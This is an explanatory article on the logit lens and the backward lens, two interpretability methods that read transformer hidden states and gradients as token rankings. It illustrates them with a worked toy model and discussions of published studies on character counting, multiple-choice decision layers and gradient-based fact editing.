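# The logit lens and the backward lens: what they show about a transformer's predictions, and when they do not help

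## How a transformer reaches a prediction, and what explaining it requires

The logit lens and the backward lens turn a language model's internal numbers into words. To predict how a text continues, a model computes long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. The logit lens converts one of these lists, taken from partway through the computation, into a ranking of words, using the same conversion that the model applies at its last step. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) applied the same conversion to the quantities that arise when someone trains or edits a model to predict a chosen word.

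Both methods belong to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They are appealing because a list of words is easier to read than a list of several thousand numbers. Whether the words explain the prediction is less clear, and depends on how the model computes and what one expects of an explanation.

### From text to probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write a longer text, the program picks one word, appends it and runs the model again. A chatbot's answer is therefore the result of many separate predictions, and the two lenses deal with one prediction at a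 time.

The units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, but Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The list that a lens produces is therefore a list of tokens, some of which are fragments of words.

The model first looks up a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token in the prompt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in the original transformer this length was 512. Each token position keeps its own vector through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, put the usual depth at 12 to 96 layers or more. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream, and the name is still used. A layer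 can remove what an earlier layer added only by adding the opposite.

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). Only attention moves information between positions. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken, but if "tired" were replaced with "wide", "it” would refer to the road. The vector for "it" starts out the same in every sentence, and attention lets the position of "it" draw on the vectors at "chicken" and "road".

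An attention head combines information from the current and earlier positions by a weighted sum. One matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query. Two others turn the vector at each position up to and including the current one into a key and a value. The model multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds up the products (a dot product), which gives one score per position. It scales the scores and turns them into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, and a last matrix brings the sum back to the width of the residual stream. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each with its own matrices.

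The MLP works on one position at a time. In the form that Katz and colleagues study, it consists of two matrices with a simple function f between them:

MLP(x) = f(x · FF1) · FF2

FF1 expands the vector, typically to four times its width. The function f then changes each of the resulting numbers separately; a common choice replaces the negative ones with zero. FF2 brings the result back to the original width. Each number in the middle is a neuron, with its own column of FF1 and row of FF2. The column determines how large the number becomes for a given input, and the neuron adds its row to the stream, scaled by that number. Some models use a gated MLP instead, as in the architecture that *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes, and the two-matrix account needs adjusting for them.

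After the last layer comes a final normalisation. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. The unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary token, then turns the result into scores: each token's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the normalised state. These scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole ending in one line, where h is the final state at the last position and U the unembedding matrix:

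probabilities = softmax(norm(h) · U)

Two features of this design made the logit lens seem worth trying. Every intermediate state has the same width as the final one, so the last step can take any of them as input. The states also appear to move toward the prediction, since Jurafsky and Martin note that the stream represents the current token in the lowest layers and usually the following token in the highest. However, training doesn't force the states in between to be readable, because the model applies its unembedding only at the end.

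Because the final state is a sum, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the logits as a sum of contributions, one from each component. This formula leaves out the final normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the contributions together. To include the normalisation, an analyst has to hold that standard deviation fixed before splitting the logits into contributions.

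### A model small enough to work by hand

A toy model with one token position, no attention and no normalisation illustrates these steps. Its vocabulary has three tokens, and its vectors have two entries. Suppose the computation has reached an intermediate state h = (h₁, h₂) = (1, 2) and one layer remains. That layer adds (h₂ − h₁, h₁ − h₂), which here is (1, −1), so the final state is (2, 1).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | e to the logit | Probability |
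|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.73 |
| Rome | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.27 |
| the | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The model predicts Paris. For any h, adding the layer's output swaps the two entries, since h₁ + (h₂ − h₁) = h₂ and h₂ + (h₁ − h₂) = h₁. Real layers are much less tidy, but they too can change what an entry of the vector stands for.

### The backward pass

The computation described so far is the forward pass. Training also requires a computation that runs backward, from the output to the weights (the numbers in the matrices).

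It begins with a target token, which the model should have predicted. The loss measures how far the model's prediction was from the target, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target. If the target is "all" in the textbook example, the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number in the model, that give how fast the loss rises when that number goes up slightly. Katz and colleagues show that the gradient has a simple form at the logits. For the target token it is the token's probability minus 1, and for every other token it is just the probability. With "all" as the target, the slopes are −0.56 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that", so raising the logit of "all" lowers the loss and raising any of the others increases it. The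 gradient depends on the choice of target as well as the model's state. With "your" as the target, the same forward pass gives −0.85 for "your" and 0.44 for "all".

To carry these slopes back through the layers, we need to know how each vector depends on the one before it. The Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each entry of a later vector changes when an entry of an earlier vector changes slightly. In the toy model, a rise of 0.1 in h₁ reaches the final state by two routes. The residual stream carries it forward unchanged, adding 0.1 to the first entry. The layer subtracts 0.1 from the first entry and adds 0.1 to the second. In total, the first entry stays the same and the second rises by 0.1, so the Jacobian from h to the final state has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

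Multiplying the slopes at a later point by the Jacobian gives the slopes at an earlier one, and repeating this layer by layer extends the calculation through the whole model. The result at each layer's output is a vector δ, the backward signal (technically, the vector-Jacobian product). Katz and colleagues liken it to a hidden state of the backward pass. Because the residual stream also runs past each layer, part of the signal from the top reaches the lower layers unchanged.

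If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W on the forward pass, the gradient for W at one token position is a grid whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢ times δⱼ, where δ is the backward signal at the layer's output. This grid, called an outer product, may have millions of entries, but the two vectors x and δ determine all of them. A training step subtracts a small multiple of the grid from W. Model editing can use the same step to change a single fact. In one illustration, Katz and colleagues edit a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris".

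All of these slopes are local, meaning they describe very small changes around one forward pass. In a network with many nonlinear steps, a large change can have a quite different result.

### Three questions in one "why"

The question "Why did the model predict this?" can mean several things. For example, in *Week 1* of Northeastern University's interpretability course, the model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet".

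One way to explain a prediction is to identify which prompt tokens mattered, for example by checking whether the model still predicts "trumpet" without "Davis". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls this input attribution and defines it as the effect of removing each input token. Measuring this effect requires running the model again, but not access to its internals. A common alternative is gradient attribution, which scores tokens by how the output responds to small changes in them.

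An engineer who hopes to repair a model is more likely to ask which attention heads and MLPs mattered. The answer depends on the kind of effect being measured. A component's direct effect is what it adds to a logit without passing through later layers. Its total effect is the change in the output when someone alters the component and all later layers respond. In the toy model, each unit of h₁ directly adds 1 to the logit of Paris, but the remaining layer subtracts that 1, so the total effect of h₁ on Paris is zero.

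The remaining question is whether the model represented something like jazz or brass instruments before predicting "trumpet", and whether later layers used that information. The two are separate, because a state can contain information that no later layer uses.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. We can learn that "Davis" was decisive without learning where in the network it had its effect, and we can list the important MLPs without knowing what they contributed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) make similar distinctions in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They train models to describe the influence of input tokens, the causal structure of internal activations and the information that internal features encode, and treat these as separate tasks. The logit lens mostly provides evidence about intermediate content. The lecture *Interpretability*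 lists it under "What does the model know?" and covers "How does the model compute?" under a separate heading, with different methods. That placement seems right, although people often present lens results as if they explained how the model computes.

### What to ask of an explanation

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Three tests are useful for judging faithfulness, and an explanation can pass one while failing another.

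*It is consistent with the results of interventions.* If an explanation attributes the prediction to part of the state, then changing that part should change the prediction in the way the explanation implies. In the toy model, for example, the second entry of h = (1, 2) supports Paris, even though Rome's unembedding vector, (0, 1), suggests that it supports Rome. Setting that entry to zero changes the final state to (0, 1), raises the probability of Rome from 0.27 to 0.67, and lowers that of Paris to 0.24.

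The Northeastern course describes a less artificial case, in which researchers applied the logit lens to a model translating French into Chinese and found English words in the middle layers. The model may be translating by way of English, but the course offers two other explanations. The unembedding matrix may favour English tokens whatever the input, or the pattern may be a by-product of how the tokeniser splits text. More logit lens readouts will not show which explanation is right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a position paper, gives the general reason, which is that observation establishes only that an internal state and a behaviour occur together. An intervention supports a claim about the edit's effect, but only on some measure, such as the average change in token probabilities over a set of prompts. The paper argues that, without controlled supervision,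 researchers largely cannot verify what the model would have done on one particular prompt under an edit that nobody made.

*An explanation should predict behaviour on new cases.* Many explanations can fit a single prompt once the output is known. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations as surrogate models, simpler stand-ins for the network, and scores them by how far their answers differ from the network's own predictions or from its response to interventions. On this view, an explanation must predict results before they are seen. For the toy model, "The last layer swaps the two entries" predicts that h = (3, 1) will give Rome a higher probability than Paris. This is correct, since the logits are 3 for Rome and 1 for Paris. "The model prefers Paris" fits the original case equally well but gets this one wrong.

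*It adds something to a simpler method.* A true explanation can fail this test of usefulness. Running a model on a few dozen altered prompts takes little compute and requires no access to its internals, and it may be enough to find out whether the model depends on the name "Davis". A lens that displays "trumpet" one layer before the model outputs "trumpet" is probably accurate, but the analyst could have learned as much from the output alone. To be useful, a lens has to reveal something that prompts and outputs do not, or reveal it sooner or more reliably.

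## The logit lens: reading a hidden state as a next-token prediction

The logit lens takes the residual stream partway through the model and passes it directly to the final normalisation and the unembedding, as though the remaining layers did not exist. For a state h and unembedding matrix U, the result is

lens(h) = softmax(norm(h) · U)

Many papers write the unembedding matrix as W_U and put it on the left, so the same expression appears as softmax(W_U norm(h)). *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, uses this form. After the last layer, the formula is the same as the model's output step, so the lens must reproduce the model's probabilities. The study confirms this for every prompt, which is an easy way to catch coding errors.

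The method needs no training and only one forward pass. Analysts usually apply it at every layer and token position. They usually display the results as a grid in which each cell shows the top token and one number, such as its probability, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes.

### What the formula measures

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the lens from the way a transformer adds things up. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the final state is the current state h plus everything the later layers add. If we call those later outputs F₁ to Fₖ, the model's logits are

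norm(h + F₁ + … + Fₖ) · U

Setting all the F terms to zero leaves norm(h) · U, which is the logit lens before the softmax. (The derivation assumes that each layer normalises its own input and leaves the stream itself alone, which is by far the more common design among leading models.)

The lens therefore shows what the model would output if all the later layers were deleted, which measures the direct effect of the state so far. Deleting the layers amounts to replacing their outputs with zero. Other replacements are possible, and Belrose and colleagues call the choice of zero "somewhat arbitrary". If the later layers add roughly the same vector for every input, the network may have come to rely on that vector, and the lens removes it too.

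We think it is misleading to describe the readout as what the model "believes" at a given layer, as people often do. The model never produces an output from layer 20, for example, and training never scores what that layer would have produced. Later layers also receive the whole vector, not just the tokens at the top of its readout. *What do your logits know?* (2026) more carefully describes the lens as giving the model's prediction "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream".

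In the toy model, the intermediate state is (1, 2), so the lens gives Rome a logit of 2 and Paris a logit of 1, or probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The model's actual output is the reverse, with Paris at 0.73. The lens correctly shows that the model would output Rome if we deleted the last layer. But the last layer turns the entry behind Rome's score into support for Paris, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model first favoured Rome and then switched to Paris.

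*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the lens as correlational rather than causal. This is right for the question analysts usually care about, which is whether later layers use the information behind a token in the readout. The lens gives only the result of a much cruder intervention, skipping all the later layers.

### What nostalgebraist found in GPT-2

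In *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 blog post that introduced the method, nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The main test text was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

The readouts moved gradually towards the final prediction and often came close to it long before the last layer. In the earliest layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, although some of these phases were missing at some positions. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". The readouts converge to the model's final output even when that output is wrong. After "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the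 final prediction was a comma. The real text continued with "billion", so the early guess was arguably closer to the truth.

The top token at each layer shows only part of the progress, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final prediction across layers. In most cases the set of likely tokens had shrunk sharply by the middle layers, though the order of the leading candidates could still change.

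GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into scores at the end, so applying the lens before the first layer returns approximately the input token. Surprisingly, after a single layer, the readout already resembled the final output more than the input. nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 converts its inputs into predictions almost immediately and uses the remaining layers to refine them.

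An addendum softened this claim. The original comparison used KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A commenter pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance, because its value depends on which distribution comes first, so a large jump in it does not show that the input has gone. When nostalgebraist plotted the input token's rank instead, it fell from first place after one layer but often stayed in the hundreds or thousands. A token chosen at random would rank about 25,000th, so some trace of the input often remains in the readout.

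In one example, the text begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and later repeats "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" after the repeated words, but the token ranked poorly there until the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", it ranked unusually well throughout the layers. Plausibly, the information stayed at the earlier position until attention copied it to the later one. If so, the lens could not have shown "plasma" at the later position before then, because each readout covers only one position.

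Nostalgebraist based these findings on a few passages, judging the results mostly by eye, and warns that the lens shows only some of what the activations contain. The lens also works well on the model used in the post but fails on several other model families.

### Why the method can work at all

As nostalgebraist points out, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then return nonsense. The last layer of the toy model does something similar when it swaps the two entries.

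The post gives two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen in GPT-2. The first is that each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it, so the vector stays the same by default, and each direction tends to keep its meaning unless there is a reason to change it. The second is weight decay, a common training method that penalises the squares of the weights. If one layer changes the stream by one unit using a weight of 1, the penalty is 1. If two layers make the same change using weights of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Weight decay therefore favours many small steps in the same direction over one large step.

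The derivation above suggests a further reason. Anything a layer writes to the residual stream reaches the unembedding unless a later layer cancels it, so a layer that writes in the unembedding's format improves the prediction without needing later layers to translate its output.

These are all tendencies, and they do not fully explain what nostalgebraist saw. If the model takes many small steps, the readouts in the lower layers should still look like the input. nostalgebraist expected the readouts to change gradually somewhere in the middle of the network, but found a jump at the first layer.

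### Direct logit attribution

The lens treats the state as a single object, but the same arithmetic can divide it into parts. The final state is the sum of the starting vector and the output of every attention layer and MLP, and an attention layer's output is itself a sum over its heads. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, the logit of a token with unembedding vector u is

(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) · u = c₁ · u + c₂ · u + … + cₙ · u

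where each c is one component's output. The term c · u is that component's direct logit attribution, which *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends for isolating the contribution of a single layer or head. In the toy model there are two parts, the state and the output of the last layer, (1, −1).

| Token | From the state (lens reading) | From the last layer | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
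| Rome | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| the | −3 | 0 | −3 |

In the table, the state and the last layer contribute equally to the logit of Paris. The sums are correct, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if the state were different. The state's contribution comes entirely from its first entry, yet changing that entry has no total effect on the logit of Paris because the last layer cancels the change. Direct attribution leaves out such responses by later layers, which can be substantial in real models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer is removed, later attention layers partly compensate.

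With the final normalisation included, and s standing for the standard deviation of the complete final state, a component's term becomes

((c − mean(c)) / s × gain) · u

The learned offset adds a fixed amount to each token's logit and does not come from any component. With s fixed at its value from the actual forward pass, the terms still add up exactly to the logit. However, each component's term only approximates the effect of removing that component, because removal would also change s and rescale the other components' terms.

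For example, suppose the normalisation divides a vector by its length, the final state is (3, 4), and the token's unembedding vector is (1, 0). The length is 5, so the logit is 3/5 = 0.6. A component that contributed (0, 4) receives an attribution of zero for this token. But without the component, the state would be (3, 0), with length 3, and the logit would rise to 1. The component's true direct effect is therefore −0.4, all of it through the normalisation.

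Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they compared each attention head's attribution to the correct token with the change in that token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They then replaced the standard deviation with a constant, one normalisation layer at a time, fine-tuning the model in between. The discrepancy fell to zero, as it must once s is constant. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the modified models predicted text only slightly worse than the best versions with normalisation, with a loss 0.03 to 0.1 higher on one of the test sets.

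The 49% error may affect the sizes of the attributions more than their pattern. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) used the logit lens to interpret individual MLP neurons in GPT-2, and an appendix repeats the analysis by measuring the neurons' direct effects with interventions. The results differ in magnitude but support the same conclusions. This is only one task in one small model, so we would trust direct attribution for choosing which components to examine, but would want an intervention before quoting a number.

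### Character counting: a late failure that the lens helped locate

Language models often fail to count the letters in a word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked whether the models lack the information or fail to use it. Their prompts took the form "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers split evenly between 1, 2 and 3. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to the 33% that guessing would give. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" to nearly every prompt, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three counts.

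To test whether the models' hidden states contained the count, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a hidden state. They trained a separate probe for each layer and letter and tested it on words it had not seen. At the last token of the word, the probes recovered the count more than 80% of the time in most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly. At the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, probe accuracy was consistently below 80% in the Qwen model for which the paper gives this comparison. Some information therefore seems to be lost between the word and the end of the prompt.

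Datta and colleagues next used the logit lens on roughly 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly, tracking the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct count. They took readings before the attention part and before the MLP part of each layer so that they could attribute changes in the gap to one part or the other. The gap widened mainly at the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute about 4 percentage points of suppression to the MLP in the second-to-last layer, 9 to the attention heads in the final layer and 8 to the final MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP accounted for nearly all of the suppression, about 7.5 points. The results varied considerably between prompts.

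The logit lens shows that Qwen's preference for "1" takes hold in the last two layers, which is useful for knowing where to look. Tests of the model's answers had already shown that Qwen nearly always says "1", but they could not have identified the layers.

However, the paper's conclusion that models compute the right answer and then suppress it combines different kinds of evidence. The claim that the right answer is present rests on the probes. The lens results do not establish it, because the gap between the probabilities of the wrong and right answers can widen when the wrong answer gains probability, even if the right one never had much. Some widening was also inevitable if both probabilities started near zero, because the researchers selected prompts on which the model's final answer was wrong. The lens does show where in the model the gap widens.

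The interventions support a narrower claim. Datta and colleagues paired a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" with an altered version containing a different word or letter. They then used activation patching, copying internal states from the model's run on the original prompt into its run on the altered one, and measured how far this restored the preference for the original answer. No attention head stood out as the carrier of the count. Patching in one late head in Qwen2.5-3B, which the paper places in the final layer, reduced the preference for the correct answer by around 10–15% on the restoration scale. This fits the lens result for attention in Qwen. But the patching experiments included only prompts on which the model already favoured the correct count over the average of the main competing answers, whereas the lens results come from prompts it got wrong.

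The claim that the final MLP is a main cause of the failure depends on lens readings. No layer follows the final MLP, so a reading taken just before it shows what the model would output without it, provided that the reading uses the model's final normalisation. Datta and colleagues describe applying the normalisation that corresponds to each state's place in the network, so their readings may differ somewhat from that output. The same reasoning doesn't extend to the final attention heads, because removing them would also change what the MLP does. The readings also don't imply that the model would count correctly without the final MLP, since narrowing the gap by 8 points may leave "1" in the lead. Datta and colleagues did not test a repair, which they list among the study's limitations.

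*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) offers a rival explanation, based on a related counting task. It also finds that probes recover the count almost perfectly while lens accuracy stays low, but it proposes that the model stores the count in a direction that has little effect on the unembedding's output. On this account, no later component needs to suppress the count. At the position where the model answers, lens accuracy peaks at about 42% and the final output is right about 39% of the time, so little accuracy could be lost after the peak. The tasks differ, and each explanation could be correct for its own task. A direct test would be to remove the supposed suppressors from the letter-counting models and see whether accuracy improves.

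### The "hard decision layer"

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) make a stronger claim based on the lens alone. They gave four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters 100 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets, and used the lens at each layer to rank the four option labels, A to D. They define the hard decision layer as the one where the label the model eventually chooses rises most in rank, on average, and they argue that the model commits to its answer there.

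The layer with the largest gain in accuracy was the same across all four datasets for Qwen (layer 25 of 36) and Mistral (20 of 32), and across three of the four for Llama (18 of 32) and Granite (32 of 40). This consistency is more interesting than the existence of such a layer, since some layer must have the largest gain. The gain can also be large. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the accuracy of the Qwen readouts rose from 0.26 before the layer, about what guessing would give, to 0.87 after it, close to the model's final accuracy of 0.86.

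Aravindan and Kejriwal did not test the claim causally, by altering an internal state and checking whether the answer changes. Their "ablations" change the format of the questions, such as the number of options or the use of numerals instead of letters. They also fine-tuned two of the models and found the layer in the same place in all but one comparison. These results are compatible with another explanation, in which the model has already computed the answer in earlier layers and the "decision" layer only converts it into a label that the unembedding can read. The toy model's last layer does this kind of conversion. One of the paper's results also suggests this explanation. With roman numerals as labels, the jump in Qwen was less distinct, and accuracy continued to rise from 0.57 after the layer to 0.77 at the end, although the questions were the same. To distinguish the two explanations,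 one could copy a state from one question into another just before the layer and check whether the first question's answer comes with it.

Aravindan and Kejriwal also suggest that developers could remove the layers after the decision point, up to 44% of them in Llama, without losing accuracy on multiple-choice tasks. They did not run a pruned model, but the lens comes close to a direct test because it shows what the model would output without the later layers. The readings support the suggestion for Qwen with lettered options, but mostly not for Llama, whose accuracy rose by a further 0.14 to 0.17 after the decision point on three of the four datasets (for example, from 0.63 to 0.80 on CommonsenseQA). Even for Qwen, the comparison covers only the four labels, and a pruned model might give some other token a higher probability than any of them.

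## The backward lens: reading a gradient as tokens

The logit lens applies the unembedding to vectors from the forward pass. Many vectors from the backward pass also have the same width as the residual stream, so the unembedding can turn them into a ranking of tokens too. Katz and colleagues believe they were the first to try this, and their work won a Best Paper Award in 2024 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. They wanted to know what a training step writes into a model's MLPs, where many researchers think models mainly store facts. This is a question about learning, and it is less clear that the answer also helps to explain a prediction the model has already made.

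### What a weight gradient consists of

For a single token position, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input x and the backward signal δ. All the positions in a prompt pass through the same matrix, so the full gradient is a sum with one term per position:

gradient = x₁ᵀδ₁ + x₂ᵀδ₂ + … + xₙᵀδₙ

The subscripts number the positions. In each term, every row of the grid is a multiple of the same vector, so the grid has rank 1. A sum of n such grids has rank at most n, so the rank of the gradient cannot exceed the number of tokens in the prompt, which is the paper's first lemma. The rank is lower than n only if some of the vectors are zero or combinations of the others.

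The lemma makes the gradient small enough to inspect. In each layer of GPT2-medium, the gradient of the second MLP matrix has 4,096 rows of 1,024 numbers, or about four million entries. The model splits "Lionel Messi plays for" into six tokens, so every row of the gradient for this prompt is a combination of the same six backward signals. An analyst can project those six signals instead of all 4,096 rows.

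The last layer is an exception. In lower layers, attention can still carry an MLP's output from an earlier position to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. No attention follows the last layer's MLP, so its output at earlier positions cannot affect the loss. The signals at those positions are exactly zero, and the gradient has rank 1.

### Inputs for the first matrix, signals for the second

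The unembedding accepts only vectors of the residual stream's width. Among the inputs and backward signals of the two MLP matrices, only the inputs to the first (FF1) and the backward signals for the second (FF2) have that width, so Katz and colleagues read those.

Only the FF2 readout adds to what the logit lens shows. The FF1 readout is the logit lens applied to the MLP's input, so it contains nothing from the backward pass. In layer 14 of GPT2-medium, it gives "football" and "golf" at the word "plays" and "Team" at the word "for". The readout would be the same for any target token, because the target affects only the coefficients that multiply the MLP's inputs in the gradient.

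### Why the target comes out at the bottom

The starting point is the slope of the loss at the logits, which is p − 1 for the target token and p for every other token, where p is the token's probability. To carry these slopes back to the final state, the backward pass multiplies each token's unembedding vector u by its slope and adds up the results. Leaving out the final normalisation, this gives

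δ = (p(target) − 1) · u(target) + the sum of p(k) · u(k) over all other tokens k

Only the target has a negative coefficient. In the toy model, the final state gives Paris a probability of 0.73 and Rome 0.27. With Rome as the target, the signal at the final state is about (0.72, −0.74). Its dot products with the unembedding vectors are 0.72 for Paris, −0.74 for Rome and 0.01 for "the".

Rome is last because the gradient points in the direction that increases the loss. A training step subtracts the gradient, so it adds what is at the bottom of the list and removes what is at the top. An analyst therefore has to read the list from the least probable token upwards.

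In the paper's second lemma, Katz and colleagues describe this signal as dominated by the target's embedding (its unembedding vector). We think this depends on the model's output. The coefficients add up to zero, so the target's negative coefficient is equal in size to all the positive ones together. If the model spread its probability over thousands of tokens, the target's coefficient is much larger in size than any other. If the model gave nearly all the probability to one wrong answer, that answer's coefficient is almost as large in size as the target's, as with Paris in the toy model. The target also may not have the lowest score, because tokens with similar unembedding vectors affect each other's scores. When Katz and colleagues edited Llama2-7B to complete "Eddy Cue is employed by" with "BBC" instead of "Apple", "BBC" was only the third-lowest token at the end of the prompt, and "Apple"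 was often at the top.

Without the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of δ with the token's unembedding vector, which is exactly the rate at which the loss would change if a little of that vector were added to the layer's output. The token with the lowest score is the one whose vector would reduce the loss fastest. The score describes the effect of a small intervention at one point in the network, and it doesn't imply that the model represented the token there.

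### Imprint and shift

Researchers often describe an MLP as a key-value store. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) sets out a per-neuron version, in which a neuron's column of FF1 is its key and its row of FF2 is its value. The paper's third lemma shows how a training step changes each.

Suppose the prompt has one position, the MLP's input is x, and η is the size of the step. For a neuron with column c in FF1, let g be the slope of the loss at that neuron's number before the function f. The step replaces c with c − η · g · x. In other words, it adds a multiple of the input to the key or subtracts one. If the same input comes through again, the neuron's number is

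x · c − η · g · ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the dot product of x with itself, which is positive. The number therefore rises if g is negative, meaning that a larger number would have reduced the loss, and falls if g is positive. Katz and colleagues call this the imprint. A higher number usually makes the neuron more active, although in GPT-2 the function f, called GELU, reverses direction for inputs below about −0.75.

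For FF2, let a be the neuron's activation and r its row. The step replaces r with r − η · a · δ. With the same activation, the neuron then writes

a · r − η · a² · δ

Since a² is never negative, every active neuron moves the MLP's output opposite to δ, whether its activation is positive or negative. The target's embedding has a negative coefficient in δ, so the output moves towards the target, and this movement is the shift.

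For example, suppose the toy model's final state (2, 1) includes the output of an MLP, and η times the sum of the squared activations is 1. With Rome as the target, the step changes the final state by (−0.72, 0.74) to (1.28, 1.74), which raises the probability of Rome from 0.27 to 0.61.

The derivation considers the two matrices separately and follows one position at a time. An actual step changes both, so the imprint also alters the activations on which the shift depends, though only slightly if the step is small. Overlap between positions can matter more. If the inputs at two positions are similar, the update from one also changes the neuron's response at the other, by an amount proportional to x₁ · x₂.

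This algebra holds for any network with two matrices in this arrangement, whatever it was trained to do. Only experiments can show whether the vectors also correspond to recognisable tokens in a real language model, and in which layers.

### What 100 edits showed

Katz and colleagues sampled 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs factual prompts with false answers to use as editing targets. For each prompt, they ran one backward pass on several sizes of GPT-2 and on Llama2-7B, using plain gradient descent and no batching.

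Outside the last layer, the rank of the FF1 gradient equalled the prompt length more than 98.5% of the time, and otherwise fell short by one or two. In the last layer the rank was 1, as expected. The lemma guarantees that the rank can't exceed the prompt length, so the experiment adds only that the rank nearly always reaches that limit. An analyst therefore usually can't use fewer vectors than the prompt has tokens without losing part of the gradient, though many of the vectors are very small.

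The readouts resemble those of the logit lens, except that the target token tends to rank lowest instead of highest. When the researchers edited GPT2-small to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", "Paris" was the lowest-ranked token in most layers, and related words such as "Macron" also appeared. The readouts in the lower layers were harder to interpret. Across the 100 prompts, the target was among the least probable tokens in the last position's signal in most layers of GPT2-medium, GPT2-xl and Llama2-7B, though this pattern was weaker in the first few layers. Signals at other positions generally showed the same pattern, but less consistently.

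The size of the signals is more informative about where the updates happen. In GPT2-xl, the 48-layer model that nostalgebraist used, the large signals were on the tokens of the prompt's subject (such as "Lionel Messi") in the early layers, and on the last token of the prompt around the second quarter of the layers. Most other signals were close to zero. Katz and colleagues suggest that the updates to the subject may change the information that attention later carries to the end of the prompt, but they did not test this hypothesis.

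They also checked whether a few signals represent the whole matrix. For the Messi prompt, edited from "Barcelona" to "Paris", they projected all 4,096 rows of one FF2 gradient in GPT2-medium. The rows with the largest norms (lengths) were nearly identical to the signal at "for", apart from the sign, and had "Paris" at one end of the token list. The rows with the smallest norms gave the same tokens as a vector of zeros. This supports reading only a few signals, but the check covered only one layer and one prompt.

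The signals also contain the model's original answer. In the later layers it ranked fairly high, so the training step subtracts it, although it stood out less than the target. The models answered about 84% of the CounterFact prompts incorrectly, mostly with words such as "a", "is" and "the". For most prompts, the step therefore replaced a function word with a name rather than one fact with another, so examples like Messi and Barcelona are tidier than the typical case.

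### Editing with one forward pass

If the important part of an FF2 update is the target's embedding, we should be able to edit the model by writing that embedding into FF2 directly, without a backward pass. Katz and colleagues tested this with a method they call forward pass shifting. They run the prompt once, record the neuron activations at the last position in a chosen layer, take the outer product of these activations with the target's embedding, and add a multiple of the result to FF2. If the target has several tokens, they use the first.

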